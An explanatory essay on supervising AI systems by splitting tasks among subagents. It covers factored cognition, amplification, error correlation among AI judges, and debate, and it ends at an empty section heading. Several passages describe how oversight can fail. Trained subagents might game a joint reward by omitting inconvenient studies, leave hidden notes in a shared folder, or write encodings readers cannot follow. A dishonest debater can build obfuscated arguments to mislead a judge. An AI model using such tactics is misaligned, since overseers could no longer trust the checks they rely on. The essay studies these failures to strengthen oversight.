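# Task decomposition for oversight when AI subagents adapt

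## What oversight by decomposition assumes

Oversight by decomposition is a way to supervise an AI system on work that is too large or too hard for anyone to judge as a whole. Someone splits the task into subtasks, an overseer (a person or another model) judges each result, and people rely on the combined answer because its parts passed. In many current systems, a model called the orchestrator splits the task, gives each subtask to a subagent (another AI model or a separate run of the same one), and combines the results. This method is sound only if the parts stay separate in certain ways. Subagents that learn, keep notes or respond to one another may not stay separate, and then passing every check can be poor evidence that the combined answer is right.

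### Work that nobody can judge whole

A developer trains a model by scoring what it does. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can score the labels on a set of photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither kind of scoring works, which it calls "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A person might judge such work years later by its consequences, but learning that way is very slow. In practice, developers use a proxy they can measure now, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a system that optimizes hard for the proxy can raise it by manipulating the users.

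One option is to give the judge something smaller to evaluate. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research group Ought, gives this idea its usual name and defines it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". The qualifier "mostly" is important. Ought's thought experiment starts with a person who has 15 minutes and a computer, and who therefore cannot say much about an unfamiliar branch of physics. The person then gets 100 equally able and motivated assistants, each with 15 minutes of their own, who work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Each assistant then gets 100 assistants too. The question is which problems would stay out of reach, however many layers were added. Ought and others have since run experiments on this.

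Christiano and colleagues turned the thought experiment into a training method, iterated amplification and distillation. It starts with a person, H, and a weak model, X. In the amplification step, H receives a question, thinks of a useful subquestion, puts it to a copy of X, reads the answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds answers the original question. H with several copies of X does better than X alone. In the distillation step, the developers train X to produce the same answer without the subquestions. The improved X then assists H, and the loop repeats. Because human time is scarce, another model learns to imitate H's choices and does most of the decomposing.

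The 2018 experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program standing in for the person. X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues stated plainly that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can decompose real work.

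The design assumes that each subquestion goes to an independent copy of X and that every copy learns only to solve the problem it is given, so "We don't need to manage incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". Christiano and colleagues expected the trained X to reach its answers in its own way rather than by decomposition. They counted this as an advantage because solving a problem whole is often more efficient. But an overseer who read every subanswer during training has still not seen how X works afterwards.

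Process supervision applies the same idea to a single line of reasoning by scoring each step, either alongside the final answer or instead of it. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) compares this to the way engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its plan and its modules well. The approach has worked well in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a grading model selected the best of 500 candidate solutions to each problem, and a grader trained on individual steps selected better solutions than one trained on final answers, at every amount of training data. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* adds the safety argument that rewarding steps reinforces reasoning people approve of, while rewarding answers may also reinforce bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. However, steps in a mathematical solution are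 unusually easy to judge individually compared with steps in most other work.

### Four conditions, and a report on iron tablets

One example, adapted from one of Ought's, is a report on whether iron supplements help people who are tired. A searcher finds the relevant studies, and a summariser condenses them into two pages. A checker compares the summary with the studies and flags mismatches. An orchestrator joins the pieces, and the overseer, a busy doctor, reads the checker's notes and perhaps samples a study or two. The interface consists of the messages and files that pass openly between these components, and nothing else is supposed to pass between them.

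*Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, requires that agents be able to do subtasks in parallel "without relying on each other or the overall task". This requirement combines at least four conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

*Local checkability* means that an overseer can judge a subtask's result from that subtask's own input and output. The doctor can more or less check the summary this way, by comparing it with the studies. The search is harder to check because a list of twelve real and relevant studies looks convincing even if it omits a larger trial that found no effect, and the doctor can discover the omission only by searching again. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. Existing oversight schemes assume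 that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each subtask, but some subtasks are matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much weight an experiment deserves. They think splitting still helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

*Independent errors* means that one component's mistake does not make another's more likely. For example, a summariser might make the common mistake of reading "no significant effect" as "no effect". If the checker is a second run of the same model, it may well misread the sentence the same way, and the doctor sees no flag. The condition also fails when one component passes its error on to the next. If the searcher misses the awkward trial, the summary will almost certainly be overconfident.

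Oversight by decomposition also assumes *separate incentives*, meaning that no component earns reward for effects it produces through another. Suppose the developers train the searcher and the summariser on a joint reward, a single score for the finished report that is higher when the checker raises fewer flags. Studies with tidy conclusions produce fewer flags, so the searcher can raise its score by leaving out the untidy ones, without ever handing over a study that anyone could fault.

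Finally, a *closed interface* means that components influence each other only through the channel the overseer can see. The three agents might share a folder for temporary files. If the searcher leaves a note there about which trials the checker tends to query, and the summariser reads it, the doctor doesn't see the whole exchange, even though there is nothing wrong with any official message.

If one of these conditions is breached and the overseer does not know it, the breach is a hidden dependency. The overseer's ignorance matters as much as the breach, because an overseer who knows about a breach can compensate for it. For example, a doctor who knows that the summariser and the checker are the same model can discount the checker's approval or ask a colleague to reread a sample. Otherwise, the doctor will treat the summary and the approval as two independent opinions.

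### What a row of passed checks is worth

The claim an overseer wants to make has a simple form. Write B for the event that the whole report is bad, and C₁ to Cₙ for the events that the n local checks pass. The decomposition is valid to level ε if

P(B | C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ) ≤ ε, for components in state θ₀.

Here θ₀ is the state of the components at the time of testing: their weights, instructions and memory contents. The statement covers only that state.

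To get a value for ε, let δᵢ be the chance that part i is bad and passes its check, and let δ₀ be the chance that all the parts are good but the whole report is bad. The probability that a report is bad and passes every check is at most δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δₙ, because at least one of these events must have occurred. Dividing this sum by the share of runs in which all the checks pass gives ε. If there are three parts, all four δs are 1%, and all the checks pass in 80% of runs, ε is 0.04/0.8, or 5%.

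A sum of this kind is a valid bound whether or not the parts fail together. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact for a stack of three safety layers. If the layers hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. At 99% each, that lower bound is 97%, and full independence would raise the probability only to 97.03%. So correlated errors barely matter where every part has to be right. They matter within a single part, when the overseer has lowered its δ by assigning several reviewers to it.

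The conditions on incentives and interface mainly protect δ₀, which no local check measures. For example, if the searcher leaves out untidy studies, the report misleads even though each included study is sound and the summary is faithful to them. Everything else depends on θ₀. Bensalem and colleagues state that when the underlying model is updated or replaced, the probabilities must be estimated again from new runs.

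### A promise holds while its assumption does

Software engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago. The number of states a program can be in multiplies with each added component, so engineers prefer to verify components one at a time. But few components behave correctly in every setting, and *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) explains that an engineer has to assume some conditions on a component's surroundings to check it at all. Amir Pnueli addressed this with assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositional specification in rewriting logic* (2019) dates to 1985. Each component comes with an assumption about the rest of the system and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does.

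The simplest rule appears in Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the statement that whenever component M is part of a system satisfying A, the system also has property P. Then:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

In words, M₁ guarantees P if A holds, and M₂ guarantees A unconditionally, so the two running together guarantee P. In the iron report, M₁ is the summariser and M₂ is the searcher. P is that the summary states each finding correctly, and A is that every study arrives with its results section complete. Testers establish lines 1 and 2, and the conclusion follows. Suppose further training then teaches the searcher that short extracts save time, and it begins to send only abstracts. The summariser has not changed and its test results are still true, but they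 no longer establish P because line 2 no longer holds.

Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu note that this rule does not support circular reasoning, because M₂ must satisfy A without relying on M₁'s guarantee. Components that adapt to each other, like the searcher and the summariser, do not meet this condition because each one's behaviour depends on the other's.

For ordinary software, *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) concludes that verification before deployment cannot settle assumptions about an environment that is not yet fixed, so those assumptions must be monitored at run time. Recent work applies assume-guarantee contracts to AI agents. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent guarantees to issue refunds only within the authorised limit, on the assumption that a separate policy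 service supplies valid authorisation data. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes how to trace a changed condition, such as a payment provider's new access policy, to every contract whose proof relied on it. Such tracing helps if someone wrote the assumption down and notices the change. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no compositional method that works for arbitrary arrangements of language-model agents, and it treats assume-guarantee contracts for components with unpredictable outputs as an open challenge.

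### Three reviewers who each miss one fault in ten

Suppose the doctor replaces the single checker with three reviewers, each of whom misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from one shared blind spot, so that 5% of faults are of a kind that none of them can see. Each reviewer misses a little over one in twenty of the other faults, but all three miss the same one only about once in 7,000, so the share of all faults that gets past all three is about 5%. That is fifty times the rate if their misses were independent, even though each reviewer's own record is the same as before. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would leave the figure at about 5%.

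For a pair of reviewers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two miss faults at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

For any two of the doctor's reviewers who share a blind spot, the correlation between their misses (ρ) is about 0.47, which raises their joint miss rate from 1% to 5.3%. In Gorbett and colleagues' example, two reviewers have miss rates of 10% and 5%, and their joint miss rate is 0.5% if the misses are independent but can be as high as 5% if they are correlated. Each reviewer's individual miss rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the misses are independent.

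### Where dependence comes from

Components may fail together because the task links them, because they share a model, or because they have adapted. Only adaptation bears on the claim here that learning or interaction can undo a separation that held during testing, but the other causes are common and easy to mistake for adaptation.

Some tasks can't be split cleanly, no matter who works on them. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) defines subtasks as independent when each agent can solve its own from what it observes, without knowing the answers to the others, and calls splitting a task that fails this test "premature decomposition". *When to Use Subagents* (2026) likewise starts with whether a task's dependency structure allows a split. A book summary built up page by page, for example, can be good in most respects and still, as *AGISF Week 4* (a digest of a 2023 course session)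 points out, fail to capture the plot.

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the classic account of such systems, argues that many complex systems are nearly decomposable: interactions are strong within each part and weak, though not negligible, between parts. In a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions inside them, the temperature within a room evens out in hours, while differences between rooms last for days. An analyst can treat the rooms separately over an afternoon but not over a week. Near-decomposability therefore depends on time scale as well as structure, so agents that do not appear to affect each other in a short test may still do so over a longer period.

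Errors are also correlated because some inputs are hard for everyone. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. Twenty-four of the programs failed at least sometimes, and they failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

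Using one model in several roles is likely to make this worse. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) writes the chance that a flaw escapes both the builder of a program and its verifier as the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is large when both tend to fail on the same cases. On this argument, a model tends to miss the flaws it tends to produce. Independence is therefore a property of a pair of components, and Ghanem wants developers to measure it again whenever a model changes.

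The existing measurements are discouraging because they show AI judges making many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine AI judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about what one sentence implies about another. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one question in the whole set. The panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. People often disagree about such questions, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. The models have also been superseded, but the errors of newer models need not be more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlation among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

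Pairing models from different families helps less than one would hope. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from models' internal activations, pairing across families cut the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. Mixing kinds of review looks more promising. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review in a fresh context plus one by a different model caught 56.7% of planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-context reviews, though the comparison was retrospective and the pairing was among the more favourable ones.

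Bowkis and colleagues explain how shared assumptions can weaken a conclusion. Ten research papers that each suggest a new model is safe are weaker evidence than they seem if all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave. They add that such correlations can change suddenly. If the next model gains an ability that the papers had ruled out of scope, the conclusions of all ten fail at once.

Adaptation can make components that were separate during testing depend on each other later, through training of their weights or through what they read and remember while running. Ought predicted this in 2022. A developer starts with a meaningful decomposition, then trains all the parts to improve one overall metric, which "messes with the meaning of the components". Ought's example was MuZero, a game-playing program with one network that represents the position, one that predicts what follows a move,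 and one that evaluates positions and proposes moves. The predicting network looks like a model of the game, but it need not be one, because training adjusts all three networks together for reward. A person who inspected it alone could easily misread it.

D. Sculley and colleagues at Google had reported something similar from ordinary products in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They called it CACE, for "changing anything changes everything." When engineers change one input signal and retrain the model, the weight it places on all the others may shift. The paper also described loops that run through the outside world. For example, one system picks the products on a web page, another picks the reviews, and each learns from clicks that the other has influenced. Even iterated amplification contains a small case. The model that imitates the person has to predict responses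 to X's subanswers, and X keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues anticipated this and retrained the imitator throughout.

To tell adaptation apart from a badly split task or a shared model, developers need a comparison with frozen components, whose weights they hold fixed while other parts of the system train. Suppose the checker in the iron report is frozen and the searcher trains. If the checker misses the same kinds of fault before and after, its blind spot existed before the searcher's training. If it begins to miss kinds it used to catch, and only the searcher has changed, the searcher's training is the likely cause. A frozen model can still adapt by acting on notes that another agent has left for it, so a careful test would include a run that starts with empty memory.

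## Factored cognition with workers that do not learn

Experiments in which the workers stay the same throughout give the baseline for every case in which components adapt. The first ones used people.

### People who each saw a small part

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a programming relay that Ought ran in late 2018. A volunteer worked for ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both a mathematical insight and a working program, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen them before. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of total work. They spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem they started, while one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90. Goldhaber and Evans do not conclude that relays are inefficient in general, because their players were inexperienced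 and spread thinly over the problems.

How the relays failed is more informative than the score. On one problem, 41 players in a row failed to find a one-line bug because none could understand enough of the program in ten minutes. One participant recalled spending whole turns just reading what others had tried, and made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

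Ought then turned from solving problems to checking answers, which is closer to what an overseer does. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and write a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false (the expert was at least 90% sure which). The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that were evidence against the subclaims. Each judge saw only one step, either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely the conclusion was. A claim passed only if every step passed.

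Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the best setting accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose that setting after seeing the data, and the result depended heavily on the choice. The judges disagreed so much that the best setting used almost the lowest estimate anyone gave for each step. When Ought used the median estimate and required it to reach 75%, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with about half of all the claims.

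Ought also looked closely at nine false claims that passed under a middle setting. In eight of them, judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. In three, including two of those eight, the evidence was ambiguous or figurative and could mislead anyone who saw it alone. One review called a film's characters "kids" and "brats", which made it look likely that they were high-school students. The reviewer meant immature adults, and one of them was a college graduate, but no short quotation made that clear. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, Ought describes such cases as

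P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

Local checkability fails completely here, because every judge of the step will reach the wrong verdict, even one who reasons perfectly from the step's own input. Some of the failures, however, were due to bad design. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation can show that something is absent. Ought expected that written rebuttals, simpler steps and deeper arguments would help, but had not tried them.

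### Keeping a hint out of the reasoning

Language models made such experiments much cheaper. In an early test with GPT-3, the research group EleutherAI found that writing out intermediate steps raised accuracy on simple nested arithmetic from 15% to 66%. With three levels of nesting, accuracy reached only 17%, because one wrong step usually made the final answer wrong. On word problems, where a step might require knowing that distance is speed times time, writing out the steps gave results almost no better than guessing.

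GPT-3 wrote those arithmetic steps in a single context, so each step could draw on everything before it. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a model answers subquestions in separate contexts. They asked whether the model's stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, because an overseer can't check that process by reading unfaithful reasoning.

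They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four test sets to a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and compared three ways of answering. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and then answers. In the second method, it writes subquestions and answers them, all in one context. In factored decomposition, it lists subquestions, and fresh runs of the model answer each one without seeing the original question. The model can then use those answers to revise the remaining subquestions, and once it has enough information, it answers the original question.

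Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured faithfulness in several ways. In one test, they planted a mistake in a reasoning step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. A model that ignores its stated reasoning will give the same answer. In another, they suggested a wrong answer in the user's message. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so any drop in accuracy came from an influence that a reader of the reasoning could not see.

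| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The middle column separates the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of isolation. The format alone made the final answer depend more on the written steps but did not protect against the user's suggestion. Isolation did protect against it, because the suggestion could reach a subanswer only if the subquestion included it. The model still saw the suggestion when it wrote the subquestions and gave the final answer, which probably explains the remaining loss. A different bias, in which the correct answer to every worked example was "A", produced no clear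 difference between the methods.

These figures come from one model, now several generations old. The mechanism should hold for newer models, since information that never reaches a worker cannot influence its answer. However, accuracy fell by about four points, and when an answer depends on its written steps, mistakes in those steps can change it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat that sensitivity as a sign of faithfulness, but for an overseer it also means that an undetected bad subanswer is more likely to make the final answer wrong.

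### A million moves without an error

The clearest success of decomposition with a frozen model came two years later. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. The best models of the time usually failed beyond five or six disks when they wrote out the whole solution alone.

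The system, called MAKER, combines three measures:

1. Each call to the model covers one move. The model, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini, receives the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. It returns the next move and the new position, which goes into the next call.
2. For each move, MAKER collects answers from separate calls until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
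3. MAKER throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or in the wrong format. Long and badly formatted answers tend to come from confused reasoning, and Meyerson and colleagues expected confused runs to make the same mistakes.

Short answers were wrong about once in 1,000 moves. At that rate, a run of a million moves without voting has essentially no chance of success. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

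1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999, the whole run has about a 35% chance of finishing without an error if the winning answer must lead by two votes, and a 99.9% chance if it must lead by three. MAKER made the full million moves without an error.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. To test this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move was wrong both times. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test would have a 5% chance of finding no such moves even if an average of three in 10,000 were wrong in both runs. That rate would mean about 300 such moves over the full run.

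The full run contained shared errors. If the votes had been independent, at most one or two moves would have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. The count was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and it fell when they discarded both kinds. One move still needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers they print for that move, the model misidentified the disk at the bottom of a peg as the one on top. The right answer won because it was still the most common. If the misreading had been more common, extra votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

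In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) give ρε as the lowest failure rate that voting can reach when answers share errors, where ε is the chance that an answer fails and ρ is the fraction of those failures that affect every answer at once.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The position and the previous move are all a worker needs to know about the past, so no necessary information is lost between workers. Every move has one correct answer that a program can compute, so correct votes match exactly and researchers can measure the error rate in advance. The moves are also much alike, and the prompt supplies the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues call following a given strategy execution, and leave the insight needed to devise one to future work. In a preliminary trial, they also had models propose and vote on ways to split the task. This worked well for multiplying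 five- and six-digit numbers, which also has a known procedure.

### Where a task can be cut

Most handoffs between agents lose information. In Anchan and Sen's model, a single agent makes more errors as its context fills up, while a fresh agent starts with a short context but has to rely on a summary. Splitting the task helps once it avoids more errors than the lossy summaries cause. Anchan and Sen measured both effects for one AI model on a ledger reconciliation task, and calculated that splitting should start to help at about ten steps. The split system did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. They did not test ledgers short enough for the single agent to do better.

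This account treats a task as a chain, in which each agent needs only what the previous one hands over. In many tasks a late step also depends on things that happened much earlier. *When to Use Subagents* represents these dependencies as a graph whose nodes are an agent's steps. Step t depends on an earlier step i if removing i from the agent's history makes its action at t noticeably worse:

Q(aₜ | oₜ, Hₜ without xᵢ) < Q(aₜ | oₜ, Hₜ) − δ.

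Here aₜ is the action, oₜ is what the agent has just observed, Hₜ is the history, xᵢ is the earlier step, Q is the expected return and δ is a threshold. A link is a *bridge edge* if removing it splits the graph into separate pieces. A task has a clean cut only at a bridge edge, because if any other link is removed, another path still connects the two sides.

The definition is strict, as the iron report shows. The summariser needs the searcher's studies, and the checker needs both the studies and the summary. These three links form a triangle, so removing any one leaves everything connected, and none of them is a bridge edge. Yet the checker can't check the summary without its link to the studies. Bridge edges show where an agent can hand over work and forget the rest, which may not be where an overseer can check it.

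An orchestrator also has to guess where the bridge edges are before the work is done. SAIGE, the method proposed in the paper, does this after each step by estimating which later steps will need the result. If there is only one, and the link to it looks like a bridge edge, SAIGE starts a subagent for what follows. Otherwise the current agent continues. Subagents look up earlier results when they need them, instead of receiving everything at the start.

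The researchers compared SAIGE with a single agent and three general multi-agent methods, allowing at most four agents. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

| Method | Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | NL2Repo Bench (writing whole code libraries) | Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
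| Single agent | 76.7 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 53.6 |
| TDAG | 71.5 | 47.4 | 54.4 | 59.9 |
| DynTaskMAS | 68.3 | 44.2 | 53.4 | 65.9 |
| Graph-of-Agents | 67.5 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 52.7 |
| SAIGE | 75.5 | 49.2 | 55.2 | 71.8 |

All three general methods did worse than a single agent on the two coding benchmarks. Most of the decomposed methods did better than a single agent on the other two. Results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were similar. The model's weights were the same whether it worked alone or in a team, so training cannot explain why splitting the task helped on one kind of task and hurt on another.

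The paper's explanation is that coding tasks have fewer bridge edges. In a sample command-line task, many steps relied on results from much earlier steps, while in a sample everyday task, most steps relied only on the previous one or two. Everyday tasks had 2.8 bridge edges on average, enough for three or four subtasks. SAIGE's score on them peaked with four agents and fell to 64.0 with six.

This fits the theory, but the researchers identified the dependencies after the fact and show detailed maps for only one task of each kind. In the everyday tasks, SAIGE was no better overall than TDAG at finding bridge edges, although fewer of its cuts were false. So the bridge-edge account explains SAIGE's 12-point lead over TDAG less well than it explains when splitting helps.

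### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that factored cognition can get very far, even when the task is divided well. He thinks of understanding as a vast number of small routines that mostly sit idle until they become relevant. A programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other knowledge comes to mind when there is an exception, such as a file path. Byrnes compares this to a team meeting where someone listens quietly until a colleague proposes an idea that failed last week, and then speaks up. In factored cognition, he says, the worker presents a report and leaves the room, so they can't speak up if something they know becomes relevant an hour later.

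In Ought's film-review example, a reader of the whole review would object at once to the claim about high-school activists, but the judge saw only two quotations and had no reason to object.

A system can preserve what a worker finds out by storing each result for later workers to look up. SAIGE's results suggest that this helps. With four agents, looking up earlier results raised its score from 66.2 to 71.8 on everyday tasks and from 53.5 to 55.2 on research reports. With two agents, it made almost no difference.

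This answers only part of the objection, because a worker has to suspect that something matters before looking it up, whereas Byrnes's colleague speaks up without being asked. *When to Use Subagents* describes such a case, in which agents had to build the video game Doom for a simulated processor. The plan left out the link between the simulator's memory layout and the build settings. One agent kept adjusting settings that were not causing the problem, another kept testing the result and asking for a new build, and neither could break the loop.

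A designer could add an agent that reads everything and interrupts when it notices a conflict, but that agent would have to understand the whole task, which decomposition was supposed to make unnecessary. Byrnes's objection still applies to tasks where nobody can list the relevant exceptions in advance.

### From frozen workers to workers that learn

When frozen workers fail because of the task itself, trained workers are likely to fail too. Training can't give a judge the missing paragraphs of a review, and any agent that builds Doom for that processor needs the memory layout. A trained team's failure on such a task therefore doesn't show that training caused it.

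Successes with frozen workers carry over less well to workers that learn. MAKER's error rate and the near independence of its mistakes are specific to one model with one prompt. Meyerson and colleagues argue that agents who each see one small step have much less ability to collude. That is plausible for frozen workers, since each call sees only a position and a move. But all the calls use the same weights, so training the model on a joint reward for finishing the puzzle would change every copy at once. The copies might then agree more often when wrong. They might also learn to write the position in a way that helps the next copy but that a reader can't understand. MAKER wasn't trained this way, so its results can't show whether either would happen.

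Ought describes factored cognition as the work of agents "who don't know the big picture". A frozen worker does not know the big picture if the prompt leaves it out, but a worker whose reward depends on the final result can learn parts of it from the reward alone. In a comment on Goldhaber and Evans's post, one reader argued that an observer could understand a bureaucracy by following its official paperwork if everyone in it simply did their own job. The reader added that training does not produce such workers by default, and that people in real bureaucracies learn to say what the boss wants to hear.

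Even the relay players adapted a little. In the early rounds, without being told to, they began marking their notes with square brackets and strikethroughs to show later players what to read and what to skip. The marks were harmless and anyone could read them, but they show that a shared document is enough for people who work ten minutes at a time to form a convention.

Answering subquestions in separate contexts kept the user's suggestion out of the subanswers as long as the subquestions did not contain it, so the result depends on whoever writes the subquestions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say they don't know how further training would change the balance between accuracy and faithfulness. If developers rewarded the model that writes the subquestions whenever users approved of the final answer, it could learn to ask only for facts that support what the user already believes. The final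 answer would then be biased even though every subanswer was true and every worker was isolated.

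## Debate, where the debater chooses how to split the argument

In the experiments with frozen workers, no one who split a task received a reward that depended on how they split it. In debate, a model in training chooses how to split the argument and is rewarded for winning, so training can shape that choice.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In its recursive form, one model answers a question and supports the answer with several subclaims. A second model, the challenger, picks a subclaim to dispute. The first model supports that subclaim with smaller ones, and the process repeats until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. The verdict on that claim decides the debate.

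*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The challenger says one function returns a wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing through it, the challenger disputes a library call, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The challenger replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can check the version without reading the rest of the code.

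The judge checks one claim and trusts the others because the challenger should have chosen a false claim if there was one. The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with little computing power could settle very hard problems this way, but the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so the challenger would never miss a false subclaim.

Debate's designers also gave up separate incentives on purpose. They made each model's reward depend on what the other does, and they count on the conflict between the models to expose errors.

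### One false claim in 1,000

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported tests of the method with people in every role. Debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions, or make an ambiguous statement early on and later choose whichever meaning suited them. New rules dealt with these tactics. Against ambiguity, for example, a debater could question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement, which did not know where the debate had gone since. (With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part stood in for the copy.)

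One tactic still worked under the new rules. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, they could build one for every physics question they were studying.

Suppose a debater supports a false answer with ten subclaims, each of those with ten more, and each of those with another ten, for 1,000 final claims. The answer is right only if all the final claims are true, but exactly one is false. If neither side can tell which, the challenger has to guess correctly at all three levels to reach it, which happens on average in one debate out of 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). In the other 999, the judge sees a true claim and the dishonest debater wins. An honest debater with an argument of the same size wins all 1,000, so the training signal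 for honesty is a difference of one win per 1,000 debates.

Such arguments are easy to make, and the debater doesn't need to know where the mistake is. To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then assert both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, and a challenger who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater then defends each half the same way, with a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of them false. In ordinary language, the debater looks for a subclaim that is substantial enough to support the answer, would probably be true if the answer were right, and is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.

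The judge can't solve this by siding with a challenger who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger can say the same about an honest argument. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Some had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a final claim to favour the honest side. An experienced debater might sense that an argument was suspicious but be unable to explain why to a layperson.

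Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. They saw the same weakness in iterated amplification, where a decomposition can include questions that the model can't answer. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes a debater had hidden, so it is uncertain how often this tactic would succeed.

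### How prover-estimator debate works

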